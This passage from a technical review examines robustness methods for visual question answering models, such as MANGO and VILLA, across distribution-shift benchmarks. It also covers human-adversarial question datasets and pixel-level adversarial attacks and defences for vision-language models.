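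The ablations suggest that MUTANT's components were chosen for their effect on the overall score. With the extra training pairs but none of the new components, LXMERT scored 59.29% on "other" questions. Adding only the question-type network raised this to 61.27%. The full method scored 57.78% on these questions but had the best overall score, because it did better on yes/no and number questions. A simpler version of MUTANT is therefore better than the published one by the measure that Teney and colleagues recommend.

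MANGO uses no altered answers and no question types, so the first criticism hardly applies to it, but the second does. Li and colleagues dropped the KL penalty only on this benchmark. They also used their highest rate of text masking here and, for the large model, a lower learning rate for the noise generator than on any other benchmark. The benchmark has no validation set that contains the shift, so they probably chose these settings by comparing test scores. Such a search could by itself produce a gain as small as 0.59 points. They also don't break down the results by kind of answer, so MANGO-large's gain of 1.78 points could come mostly from yes/no questions.

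### Rare answers under ordinary training

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, designed GQA-OOD to avoid several of these problems. Models train on GQA's usual program-generated questions. The benchmark scores common and rare answers separately, and its validation set is split the same way.

Whether an answer is rare depends on the context. Red, for example, is a common answer for roses but a rare one for violets. Kervadec and colleagues therefore used GQA's narrow question groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and kept the groups whose answers were most unevenly distributed. Within a group, an answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer. The remaining answers form the head.

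Suppose a group has 100 questions and five answers: "picture" 50 times, "mirror" 25, "clock" 15, "shelf" 7 and "star" 3. Each answer appears 20 times on average, so the limit is 24. "Picture" and "mirror" are in the head, and the other three are in the tail, so the tail can include fairly common answers such as "clock".

The relative gap between the two is

Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy

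UNITER-large scores 56.61% on the head and 48.82% on the tail, a gap of 7.79 points, or 15.96% of the tail score.

| Model | All | Head | Tail | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 53.43% | 56.49% | 48.45% | 8.04 | 16.59% |
| VILLA-base | 54.11% | 56.72% | 49.86% | 6.86 | 13.76% |
| MANGO-base | 54.47% | 57.07% | 50.24% | 6.83 | 13.59% |
| MANGO-base, from VILLA's weights | 55.79% | 58.74% | 50.89% | 7.85 | 15.43% |
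| UNITER-large | 53.65% | 56.61% | 48.82% | 7.79 | 15.96% |
| VILLA-large | 55.26% | 58.05% | 50.80% | 7.25 | 14.27% |
| MANGO-large | 56.40% | 59.55% | 51.27% | 8.28 | 16.15% |
| MANGO-large, from VILLA's weights | 56.08% | 59.03% | 51.27% | 7.76 | 15.14% |

Li and colleagues give two overall scores for MANGO-base, 55.15% in their main results and 54.47% in the appendix. The test has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions, and weighting the published head and tail accuracies by these counts gives 54.47%, so the higher score must come from another run or a mistake. Using 54.47%, MANGO-base's gain over UNITER-base is 1.04 points instead of 1.72, and its lead over VILLA-base is only 0.36 points.

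### Does the noise treat the shift?

A method that makes models less dependent on common answers should help the tail more than the head. MANGO helps the tail more for the base model, raising accuracy by 1.79 points on the tail and 0.58 on the head. For the large model, accuracy rises by 2.45 points on the tail and 2.94 on the head, so the relative gap widens slightly even though overall accuracy rises by 2.75 points.

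Neither change in the gap between head and tail accuracy is firm evidence that MANGO favours common or rare answers. If the noise changed whether the answer was right on one question in ten, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 1.2 points, which is as large as the narrowing for the base model and more than twice the widening for the large one. The safest reading is that MANGO raises accuracy on both common and rare answers. Its gains here are larger than the 0.7 and 0.8 points it added on GQA as a whole, so it may help more with lopsided question groups.

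A model can shrink the gap by doing worse on common answers, so a small gap isn't a good sign by itself. Kervadec and colleagues tested three bias-reduction methods from other researchers. One, LM, raised a standard attention model's VQA-CP v2 score from 40.1% to 52.0%. On GQA-OOD it reduced the relative gap from 16.6% to 11.5%, but tail accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2% and head accuracy from 49.1% to 35.9%. The other two methods also lowered tail accuracy. Success on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on rare answers in general. Kervadec and colleagues didn't test MUTANT.

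One of their results suggests that vision is a cause of the problem. When they gave a transformer the true list of annotated objects instead of detector features, its accuracy on the validation set hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Perhaps models default to common answers mainly when they can't recognize the object. If so, noise added after UNITER's fixed detector can't supply the missing visual detail.

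### Is shared noise a stronger regulariser?

Li and colleagues suggest that VILLA fails on VQA-CP v2 because its per-example ("local") noise regularises too weakly. They think MANGO's shared ("global") noise suits shifted data better.

VILLA-large scores 1.88 points lower than UNITER-large. Weak regularisation would explain a lack of improvement, but not a drop. Adversarial pre-training doesn't explain the drop either, since MANGO does well when it starts from VILLA's pre-trained weights. The drop must come from fine-tuning, where VILLA and MANGO differ in more than the source of their noise. On this benchmark, MANGO masks the input heavily and omits the KL penalty that VILLA normally uses. No experiment compares the two kinds of noise with the same masking and KL weight.

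The ablations also count against the explanation. Without masking, the shared noise left accuracy on VQA-CP v2 within 0.2 points of plain UNITER-base.

On GQA-OOD, MANGO beats VILLA by 1.68 points when both base models start from VILLA's pre-trained weights. MANGO gets 46 more answers right, 35 in the head and 11 in the tail. VILLA has the smaller relative gap between head and tail accuracy, both here and in the comparison of the large models. The results support the claim that MANGO is more accurate on this benchmark, but not the claim that shared noise is better at countering a shift in answers.

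### Pictures that contradict expectations

Recent tests no longer rearrange a dataset. They edit an image of something familiar so that the usual answer is wrong.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images such as a three-legged chicken and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual answer. Accuracy was 2.50% for mammals with a fifth leg. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, so the background contributes to the error.

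*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on a larger set of 554 pairs of normal and edited images. One edit, for example, gives a rabbit four ears. Each question has four answer choices.

| | Normal images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not listed here | 64.6% |
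| Qwen3.8-27B | not listed here | 62.1% |

The models chose the usual count in 77% of their errors. If they had picked one of the three wrong options at random, they would have chosen it in about a third. They gave the usual count more often for images with something removed (64% to 67%) than for images with something added (22% to 36%).

The average is much higher than the 17.05% that Vo and colleagues reported, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the two tests use different images and edits. The models' reasoning modes were off in the main experiments. Turning reasoning on for four open models raised their accuracy on edited images by 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images were altered raised the average of all 16 models by 4.3 points.

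Language bias in the VQA-CP sense comes from the question's wording, which seems to matter little here. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The bias towards the usual answer seems to come largely from recognising the subject in the picture, which VQA-CP v2 wasn't designed to test.

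### Seen but overruled

A model might make these errors because it doesn't detect the unusual detail, or because it detects the detail but still gives the usual answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues for the second explanation. Its experiments tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 recoloured objects, such as a blue banana.

At every layer, the researchers computed the scores that the model would give "blue" and "yellow" if processing stopped there. "Blue" typically overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. At the last layer, the colour in the image had the higher score in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Larger versions of the weaker models did better, with the rate rising from 58% to 87% for InternVL2 and from 75% to 96% for Qwen2-VL.

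The researchers then compared the internal vectors for the blue banana with those for a normal yellow one. The distance between them was about as large when the model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. A simple classifier could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases, so the information was present even when it didn't determine the answer.

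In another experiment, they replaced a model's internal vectors for the blue banana at one middle layer with those for the yellow banana. This switched between 60% and 84% of the answers from the image's colour to the usual colour. Replacing only the vectors at image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text positions had almost no effect.

Across seven models, the gap between the two final scores correlated at 0.847 with how often the image "won". This headline result is weaker than it looks, because the image wins when its final score is higher, so the two measures are almost the same. The final scores also don't always match the models' written answers. InternVL2's scores favoured the image's colour in 58% of cases, but its accuracy was 83.6% on 293 of the same images in a later experiment. Some of its supposed failures may therefore have been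 correct answers, which would blur the comparison between failures and successes.

In that later experiment, the researchers tried to correct the errors by changing the model's internal vectors while it was in use. They computed the average difference between vectors for recoloured and normal objects and added it at every position of an early layer. A second version adjusted selected features instead. With the best settings, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. InternVL2 gained the most, with 14 answers corrected and three new errors. Unlike MANGO's noise, these changes were designed to strengthen the evidence in the image. However, the method needs pairs of images that show which expectation to counteract.

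## How much of the robustness comes from pre-training, and how much from the noise?

Li and colleagues report that MANGO set records on seven of the nine robustness benchmarks, with gains of up to 42.92 points over earlier task-specific models. Those models are mostly smaller and have no image-text pre-training, so the gains don't measure the effect of the noise alone. Plain UNITER-large has the pre-training but not the noise, so we can split each gain into the step from the earlier model to UNITER-large and the step from UNITER-large to MANGO.

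### Splitting the reported gains

The table gives each step in percentage points. On IV-VQA and CV-VQA, a positive number means fewer flips. The size column shows how much of the step to UNITER-large is the difference between UNITER-base and UNITER-large. MMN, the baseline on GQA-OOD, is a modular network for multi-step questions.

| Benchmark | Task-specific model | Reported gain | Step to UNITER-large | Of which size | Step to best MANGO |
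|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | BAN with cycle consistency | 11.74 | 11.05 | 3.08 | 0.69 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | LOL | 12.50 | 9.61 | 4.06 | 2.89 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | LOL | 9.96 | 5.41 | 5.95 | 4.55 |
| VQA-Introspect | Pythia | 12.55 | 7.59 | 0.84 | 4.96 |
| GQA | Neural State Machine | −1.76 | −2.87 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| IV-VQA | SAAA | 0.84 | −0.67 | 0.27 | 1.51 |
| CV-VQA | SAAA | 42.92 | 41.78 | 4.01 | 1.14 |
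| VQA-CP v2 | MUTANT | −16.76 | −18.54 | 4.05 | 1.78 |
| GQA-OOD | MMN | 3.70 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 2.75 |

UNITER-large would have set six of the seven records without MANGO. The seventh, on IV-VQA, required MANGO, but it wasn't actually a record because Agarwal and colleagues had already measured a lower flip rate for SNMN. MANGO therefore makes a good model somewhat better, but it isn't why pre-trained models overtook the task-specific ones.

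Across the seven records, moving from the task-specific model to UNITER-large accounts for 80% of the summed gains. Without CV-VQA, which contributes the largest part of that sum, the share is 66%. The share varies widely between benchmarks, from 97% on CV-VQA and 94% on VQA-Rephrasings to 26% on GQA-OOD. On IV-VQA, GQA and VQA-CP v2, UNITER-large does worse than the task-specific model.

The last column is much better evidence than the UNITER-large column. It mostly compares the same network trained in two ways, and its values all lie between 0.69 and 4.96. The UNITER-large column compares UNITER-large with other networks, which change on almost every row, and its values range from −18.54 to 41.78.

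The last column measures the effect of the whole MANGO method, including masking and the KL penalty, not just the noise. On Compose, VQA-Introspect and GQA, it also reflects adversarial pre-training, because the best MANGO model started from VILLA's weights. With ordinary pre-training, MANGO-large gains 0.85 points on Compose, 4.50 on VQA-Introspect and 0.80 on GQA. Most of the 2.89-point gain on Compose therefore depends on VILLA's weights.

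### What else changed besides pre-training?

The cleanest estimate of pre-training's effect comes from training UNITER-base with and without it, and the two versions' scores differed by 5.67 points on the standard VQA test. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison on the nine robustness benchmarks, so pre-training's contribution there has to be estimated by comparing different models.

In three of the nine rows, the "task-specific" model is itself pre-trained, because LOL and MUTANT both build on LXMERT. Gokhale and colleagues also tested MCAN, which has no image-text pre-training. On Compose, UNITER-large's gain over MCAN is 6.18 points, compared with 9.61 over the task-specific model.

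Model size also matters. On VQA-LOL Supplement, UNITER-base scores half a point below LOL, so only UNITER-large beats it. The difference between the two UNITER models isn't purely an effect of size, because UNITER-large was pre-trained for 500,000 steps and UNITER-base for 200,000.

Li and colleagues attribute UNITER's robustness to varied pre-training data and practice at filling in masked image regions. But about half of UNITER's advantage on reworded questions also appears on the original questions, and its object detector could explain its lead on CV-VQA. The IV-VQA results also count against the masked-region explanation, because UNITER changes its answer more often than SAAA when irrelevant objects are erased from the image.

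A newer architecture may explain some of the consistency on reworded questions. In *Improving Robustness of VQA Models by Adversarial and Mixup Augmentation*, Nazarovs, Peng and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer modelled on UNITER. They describe no image-text pre-training, although their question encoder starts from BERT. Their baseline uses a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent rewordings of a question similarly.

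| Model | Average share of phrasings right, CS(1) | All four right, CS(4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAN with cycle consistency | 65.77% | 48.18% |
| Six-layer transformer with contrastive loss | 66.66% | 52.02% |
| UNITER-base | 71.29% | 56.31% |

The six-layer transformer closes 47% of the gap between BAN and UNITER-base in getting all four phrasings right, but only 16% of the gap in getting a single phrasing right. Pre-training is the most plausible source of most of the extra accuracy, while consistency seems easier to get without it. The three models also use different image features, which may explain some of these differences.

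### Did UNITER see the test photographs?

According to Gan and colleagues, UNITER's pre-training data includes COCO, Visual Genome, Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions. VQA v2 also takes its photographs from COCO, and GQA is built on Visual Genome's scene graphs. The pre-training data and the tests therefore share sources and may share individual photographs.

The size of UNITER's COCO pre-training set suggests that it includes images used in the robustness benchmarks. Chen and colleagues pre-trained UNITER on about 106,000 COCO images, but COCO's 2014 training split contains only about 83,000. At least 23,000 must therefore come from the validation split, whose 40,504 images are the ones used in VQA-Rephrasings. VQA-LOL, IV-VQA and CV-VQA also draw their validation questions from VQA v2, so the overlap probably affects them too.

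UNITER's pre-training included captions for these photographs but not the test questions and answers. This overlap is less serious than LXMERT's, whose pre-training included some of the validation questions. A caption such as "a dog and a cat on a sofa" could still help UNITER answer a question about the animal next to the cat.

Li and colleagues discuss overlap only for LXMERT, and they handle it inconsistently. They left out IV-VQA, CV-VQA and VQA-CP v2 because these use VQA v2 validation examples, but kept VQA-Rephrasings and VQA-LOL Compose, which also use them.

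How much the overlap helped UNITER is unknown. It can't have helped much on VQA-LOL Supplement, where UNITER-base scored 50.00%, no better than guessing, even though some questions come directly from COCO captions. Scoring the model separately on photographs inside and outside the pre-training data would measure the effect. The overlap doesn't bias the comparison between UNITER and MANGO, because both had the same pre-training.

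### What the overall average measures

Li and colleagues summarise each model with one number, the average of its scores, in which flips count as negative. UNITER-base's eight accuracy scores add up to 458.95 and its two flip rates to 49.14, while MANGO-base's add up to 473.40 and 45.43. The averages are therefore

(458.95 − 49.14) / 10 = 40.98

(473.40 − 45.43) / 10 = 42.80

One of the eight accuracy scores in the average comes from VQA v2, a standard test rather than a robustness benchmark. Without it, MANGO's gain rises from 1.82 points to 1.96.

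VQA-LOL Supplement has a larger effect. Its gain of 6.49 points is 36% of the 18.16 points gained across all ten scores. The other nine scores rise by 1.30 points on average. With the large model, Supplement and VQA-Introspect together account for 48% of the total gain.

The average also depends on the weight given to flips. MANGO-base cuts IV-VQA flips by about 14%, but because flips are already rare, this contributes only 6% of the total gain. In a chart comparing the models, Li and colleagues multiply IV-VQA flips by five. Doing the same in the average would raise MANGO-base's gain from 1.82 to 2.28 points and IV-VQA's share to 25%.

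Despite these problems, the average is useful for comparing the effect of adding noise with that of using a larger model. Going from UNITER-base to UNITER-large adds 2.39 points, and adding MANGO to UNITER-base adds 1.82. Doing both adds 4.29, which is close to the sum, so the larger model doesn't make MANGO redundant. MANGO-base also beats UNITER-large on five of the nine robustness benchmarks with less than a third of the parameters. Since the generator and the masking are used only during training, MANGO adds no computation when the model answers a question.

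### Generator noise against per-example noise

Without masking, the generator and VILLA's per-example noise each lead on some benchmarks, but VILLA also used adversarial pre-training. The last column of the table shows how MANGO-base's score changed when it started from VILLA's pre-trained weights, which is an estimate of what VILLA gained from this pre-training.

| Benchmark | Generator, image noise | Generator, text noise | VILLA-base | Effect of VILLA's weights on MANGO |
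|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | 65.42% | 65.36% | 65.35% | +0.11 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | 54.59% | 54.12% | 54.90% | −0.78 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | 52.54% | 52.95% | 56.17% | +1.09 |
| IV-VQA flips (lower is better) | 7.52% | 7.99% | 7.07% | +0.11 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 47.38% | 47.09% | 46.39% | +1.11 |

The last column suggests that adversarial pre-training helps too little to explain VILLA's lead on VQA-LOL and IV-VQA. On VQA-LOL Supplement, VILLA leads by at least 3.2 points, but using its weights raised MANGO's score by only 1.1. On IV-VQA, those weights made MANGO flip its answers slightly more often. However, VILLA also adds noise to both the image and the text, and Li and colleagues never tested the generator on both without masking.

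A fairer comparison is possible on ordinary tasks, because Gan and colleagues also tried per-example noise in fine-tuning only, starting from the same kind of standard pre-trained model as MANGO. The table shows each method's gain over the standard fine-tuning baseline in its own paper. For NLVR2 and visual entailment, which asks whether a photograph supports a sentence, Gan and colleagues report test scores for their fine-tuning-only version, while Li and colleagues report averages over several splits.

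| Model and task | Gain from per-example noise | Gain from MANGO |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base, VQA v2 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| UNITER-large, VQA v2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| UNITER-base, NLVR2 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| UNITER-base, visual entailment | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| LXMERT, VQA v2 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| LXMERT, GQA | 1.06 | 0.28 |

Per-example noise does at least as well in every row, without masking. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but they don't suggest that the generator is a better regulariser on familiar kinds of questions. The same is true of the models that start from VILLA's weights. On VQA v2, MANGO scores 73.45% to VILLA's 73.59% with the base model, and 74.20% to VILLA's 74.69% with the large one.

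MANGO's lead over VILLA is also concentrated in a few of the robustness benchmarks. When both base models start from VILLA's weights, MANGO's average is 0.71 points higher. VQA-CP v2 and GQA-OOD together account for 55% of that lead, and the Supplement benchmark accounts for another 20%. On CV-VQA, MANGO's advantage is 0.03 points, or about one image.

A clean test would start every run from the same standard UNITER weights. It would compare eight versions: no noise, random noise, per-example noise and generator noise, each with and without masking. All the noise would have the same length and affect both inputs, and the KL penalty would have the same weight throughout. Each version would keep the same settings across all benchmarks that share the VQA v2 training data, and would be run with several random seeds. Li and colleagues came closest to this test when they added masking to VILLA.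 MANGO was still ahead by about half a point on the two benchmarks they tried.

### How certain are the gains?

Li and colleagues give no error bars, so it's worth estimating how large they would be. One source of error is the limited number of test questions. If two models differ in whether they're right on a tenth of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

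√(0.1 / n)

The standard error is 0.08 points for the 162,000 questions of VQA-Rephrasings, or at most about twice that because four phrasings share each photograph. MANGO-large's gain of 0.69 points is much larger than either figure. GQA-OOD has only 2,796 questions, so its standard error is about 0.6 points. MANGO-large's gain of 2.75 points is still clear, but MANGO-base's gain of 1.04, calculated from its head and tail scores, could be chance.

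The other source of error is training. The same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the random seed and small details of the code, and adding test questions doesn't reduce this variation. LXMERT's scores on VQA-LOL suggest that the variation can be large. After training on ordinary VQA questions, LXMERT scored 50.79% on Compose and 50.51% on Supplement in Gokhale and colleagues' experiments, but 49.34% and 47.33% in Li and colleagues' experiments. Measured against the higher baselines, MANGO's gains for LXMERT would fall from 4.49 and 6.21 points to about 3.0 points on each.

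The best evidence that MANGO has a real effect is that it improves UNITER on all nine robustness benchmarks at both sizes, and LXMERT on all five that Li and colleagues tried. If MANGO had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, it would improve all nine by chance about once in 512 tries. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because several benchmarks share questions and Li and colleagues adjusted MANGO's settings for each one. Still, such a consistent pattern is hard to explain unless MANGO has some benefit, probably of one to two points on average.

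### Publication and replication

Microsoft's research site dates the paper by Li and colleagues to 15 December 2020 and lists no journal or conference for it. The three developers of MANGO soon worked on a harder test, *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues), which uses questions collected from people trying to make VQA models fail. Both pre-trained and adversarially trained models did far worse on these questions than on VQA v2.

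The work of Nazarovs and colleagues at Amazon comes closest to an outside replication. They start from almost the same objective as MANGO's for text, without the masking, but credit it to Gan and colleagues. Their generator is an LSTM, a network that processes words in order.

| Training | VQA score | CS(4), human rewordings | CS(4), machine rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive baseline | 65.10% | 52.02% | 69.47% |
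| With learned text noise | 65.97% | 52.32% | 70.50% |
| With noise fitted to rewordings | 65.24% | 53.31% | 69.91% |

Learned text noise raised the VQA score by 0.87 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in all four human phrasings rose by only 0.30 points. MANGO raised the same measure by 2.64 points for UNITER-base. The baseline for the learned text noise is already trained for consistency, which may leave less for the noise to improve.

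In the last row's version, the generator also receives the question, and an extra term keeps the noisy embeddings close to those of real rewordings. This version gained 1.29 points on human rewordings, over four times as much as the simpler noise, but lost most of the improvement in the VQA score. When Nazarovs and colleagues replaced the rewordings with similar questions from the training set, CS(4) on human rewordings fell slightly below the baseline. They tried ten versions and report no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The larger gain with real rewordings suggests that noise improves robustness to rewording more when it resembles the changes people make to a question.

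## Does training on embedding noise protect against deliberate attacks?

The benchmarks so far test generalisation, not resistance to attack. Training on embedding noise has made almost no difference against attackers who write difficult questions, and it does not limit what attackers can do with programs that compute small changes to an image's pixels.

### Questions written to fool a model

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed paid workers a photograph and had them question MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge. Workers could stop once the model gave a wrong answer or after ten attempts. Other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question required the image, and ten people supplied correct answers. For one of the resulting questions, about the brand of a television, the correct answer is LG, but one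 model answered Sony and two answered Samsung.

The workers submitted 75,669 questions. The benchmark contains only the 28,522 (37.7%) that passed the checks.

| Model | VQA v2 | Human-Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |
| UNITER-base | 71.87% | 25.16% |
| VILLA-base | 70.94% | 25.14% |
| UNITER-large | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| VILLA-large | 72.29% | 25.79% |
| BERT, given only the question | 39.47% | 26.90% |
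| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66% | 33.52% |

VILLA does no better than UNITER on these questions, and the large version does about a point worse. This is an imperfect test of the method, because VILLA also trails UNITER on VQA v2 here, but Gan and colleagues found the opposite. Sheng and colleagues didn't search for good settings, so their version of VILLA may be weaker than the original.

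The scores around 25% overstate how easily people can fool a model, since the benchmark leaves out every question that MoViE+MCAN answered correctly. The workers judged that 56% of their attempts failed to fool it. But the questions that did fool it are hard for other models too. The attacked model scores 10.33% on the benchmark, and the same network trained from a different random seed scores 26.64%, about the same as UNITER-large. About 16 points of the attacked model's failure therefore seem specific to its weights, and the rest is a weakness that all these models share.

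Numbers are the answer to 42% of the questions, compared with 12% in VQA v2, but this difference explains little of the drop in accuracy. VisualBERT, another pre-trained model, scores 70.37% on VQA v2 and 28.70% here. With VQA v2's mix of question types and the same accuracy on each type, it would still score only about 34%.

Many of the questions need skills that the models lacked. For about 15% of the validation questions, the answer is text that ordinary text-recognition software can find in the image. Half of the answers never occur in VQA v2's training set. Sheng and colleagues also list counting and outside knowledge among the causes of failure. Training with embedding noise can't teach these skills. For example, shifting a television's region feature during training won't teach a model to read the logo on the television.

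### Attacking, retraining and attacking again

MANGO's three developers and Jie Lei collected the questions for *Adversarial VQA* in three rounds. A model picked at random from LXMERT, UNITER-base and UNITER-large answered each question. Workers had up to five tries per image to fool the model and needed 1.6 on average. After each round, the team retrained the models on the new questions, and workers attacked the retrained versions. The final dataset has 243,000 questions about 37,900 images, including film frames and pictures from social media in the last round.

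The table gives accuracy on the combined test set before and after the collected questions were added to the training data. BUTD, the older attention model by Anderson and colleagues, has no image-text pre-training.

| Model | Usual training data | With collected questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 18.81% | 24.10% | 5.29 |
| VILLA-base | 19.68% | 26.08% | 6.40 |
| UNITER-large | 20.55% | 24.78% | 4.23 |
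| VILLA-large | 20.42% | 25.32% | 4.90 |
| BUTD | 19.71% | 22.78% | 3.07 |

Li and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 78.15%, 52 points above the best model. The same VILLA-base model scores 74.28% on VQA v2.

VILLA-base leads UNITER-base by 0.87 points before training on the collected questions and by 1.98 points after. Part of this lead could come from how the test was made, because workers attacked UNITER but not VILLA. BUTD, which workers also didn't attack, scored as high as VILLA-base before the extra training, even though it was trained without adversarial noise.

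The same selection effect makes retraining look less useful than it was. UNITER-base's accuracy on the second round fell from 18.55% to 17.36% after training on the first round's questions, but the second round consists of questions that fooled models retrained this way. The four models that nobody attacked all improved on each new round after training on the earlier ones, though only by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The two VILLA models gained 0.8 to 1.1 points and BUTD gained 0.5 and 1.3, so embedding noise didn't noticeably increase the benefit of retraining on earlier rounds.

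The image has little effect on these models' accuracy on the questions that fool them. UNITER-base scored 17.8%, 17.0% and 21.3% on the three rounds with its image features set to zero, and 17.9%, 18.6% and 20.2% with them intact.

Li and colleagues say VILLA gained little because noise in the embedding space hardly changes which kinds of questions and objects appear in the training data. In a sample of 900 collected questions, 30% involved counting, 21% relations between objects and 21% common sense. Adding examples of such questions helped slightly more than noise did.

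On ordinary robustness benchmarks, by contrast, MANGO's noise and masking helped UNITER-base more than the collected questions did. Adding about 142,000 of these questions to the model's training data raised its accuracy by 0.86 points on VQA-Rephrasings, 0.56 on VQA-LOL Compose and 1.36 on VQA-LOL Supplement. MANGO raised accuracy by 1.24, 1.68 and 6.49 points over the same baseline scores, though it had the advantage of settings chosen for each benchmark.

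Both datasets date from 2021, when most VQA models couldn't read text. Current models count and read diagrams far better, so these scores don't show how often people could fool them.

### Why embedding noise doesn't limit pixel attacks

A computed attack usually changes pixels, but VILLA and MANGO add their image noise after the object detector has turned the pixels into vectors. Let *h* be the detector or vision encoder and *f* the rest of the model. Training on per-example noise prepares the model for

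max L(f(h(x) + δ), y)  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who changes the pixels by η solves a different problem:

max L(f(h(x + η)), y)  with ‖η‖∞ ≤ κ

Here ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and κ is the attack budget. The training covers the attack only if ‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖ ≤ ε for every change η within the budget. Neither VILLA nor MANGO ensures this, because neither changes *h*. With an object detector, an attack could also move or remove a box, which a small shift of the existing vectors can't represent.

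In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan measured how far a pixel attack moves a model's image vectors. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the cosine similarity between the vectors of clean and attacked images averaged 0.53. If the attack doesn't change a vector's length, this means it moves the vector by 0.97 of that length. With an encoder trained to resist attacks, the similarity was about 0.95, which corresponds to 0.32 of the length.

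By contrast, VILLA's gradient steps on VQA could move a question's embeddings by only a tiny fraction of their length. The models and inputs differ, but the shift from a pixel attack is clearly of a larger order of magnitude.

### A generator can also serve an attacker

MANGO trains a generator to mislead a model so that the model can learn to resist it. An attacker can leave out the second half. With the model's parameters fixed, the attacker's problem is

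max_φ E_x [ L(f(x + g_φ(z)), y) ]

where g_φ is the generator and z its input. MANGO draws new random numbers for every example because it needs varied noise. The attacker draws z once and keeps it, because the aim is a single pattern that works on as many images as possible. A generator that always produces the same damaging vector is a failure for MANGO but a success for the attacker.

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) built such a generator in *One Perturbation is Enough*, presented at ICCV 2025, to attack models that match images with captions. They trained it with an objective that pushes an image's vector away from its own captions and towards unrelated ones, rather than with an ordinary loss on answers. The resulting pattern changes each pixel value by at most 12/255, and the attack also replaces one word of the caption.

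An attack counted as successful if it broke a match that the model had originally got right. Against the models used to train the generator, the success rate averaged nearly 90%. A pattern trained against ALBEF broke 90% of ALBEF's image-to-caption matches and between 21% and 62% of those of five other models. With a limit of 4/255, the attack was much weaker, apparently because a pattern that small can't carry enough information to work on many different images.

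This kind of attack doesn't require a generator. Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, computed a shared pattern without one, and it broke 78% of ALBEF's matches in the comparison by Fang and colleagues. An attacker doesn't need to know the question either. In *QAVA* (2025), a change to the image computed with ten unrelated questions cut a model's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, from 33.08% to 10.69%. An attack computed for the actual question cut accuracy only slightly further, to 10.48%.

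Cleaning the image helps against shared patterns, but only for some models. According to the supplement to *One Perturbation is Enough*, averaging neighbouring pixels cut the attack's success rate against ALBEF from 90% to 29% but left it at 43% for one version of CLIP. A more elaborate method, which uses an image-generating model to remove the pattern, raised another model's failure rate from 21% to 66%, probably because it also removed details the model needed.

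MANGO trains against a succession of generators, but this may not protect a model against a pixel pattern shared by every image. The encoder combines the pattern with each image's content, so the resulting shift in the embedding space can differ from one image to the next. The MANGO paper doesn't test this.

### Making the vision encoder robust

If pixel attacks do their damage in the encoder, a defence should start there. Researchers first tried fine-tuning existing encoders on attacked images. TeCoA trains CLIP to classify these images correctly. FARE and Sim-CLIP train it to keep its outputs close to CLIP's original embeddings, so that the new encoder can replace the old one in an already trained model.

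In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder from scratch on attacked images paired with text, then used attacked images again when teaching the full model to follow instructions. They report that this improved robustness on visual question answering by about 20% over earlier defences.

Malik and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2026 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects a vision encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their attacker knows the model's weights and gradients and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, but can't change the question. The simple attack takes 100 gradient steps against one correct answer. The strong attack uses several correct answers, then tries again with greater numerical precision on the images where it failed.

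The table gives average accuracy on four VQA datasets, with 500 images from each. "Later layers" means the language model and the small network that connects it to the encoder.

| Vision encoder | Clean | Simple attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.55% | 12.48% | 0% |
| CLIP, later layers adversarially trained | 36.55% | 5.89% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.54% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.37% | 21.77% | 13.12% |
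| Adversarially pre-trained on image-text pairs | 51.86% | 32.53% | 25.92% |
| The same, later layers adversarially trained | 49.44% | 34.04% | 30.19% |

Under the strong attack, the adversarially pre-trained encoder is on average 11.7 points more accurate than FARE, and it is also more accurate on clean images. Its advantage under attack is 18.5 points on each of two datasets and 10.8 on a third, but FARE is 0.9 points more accurate on VizWiz.

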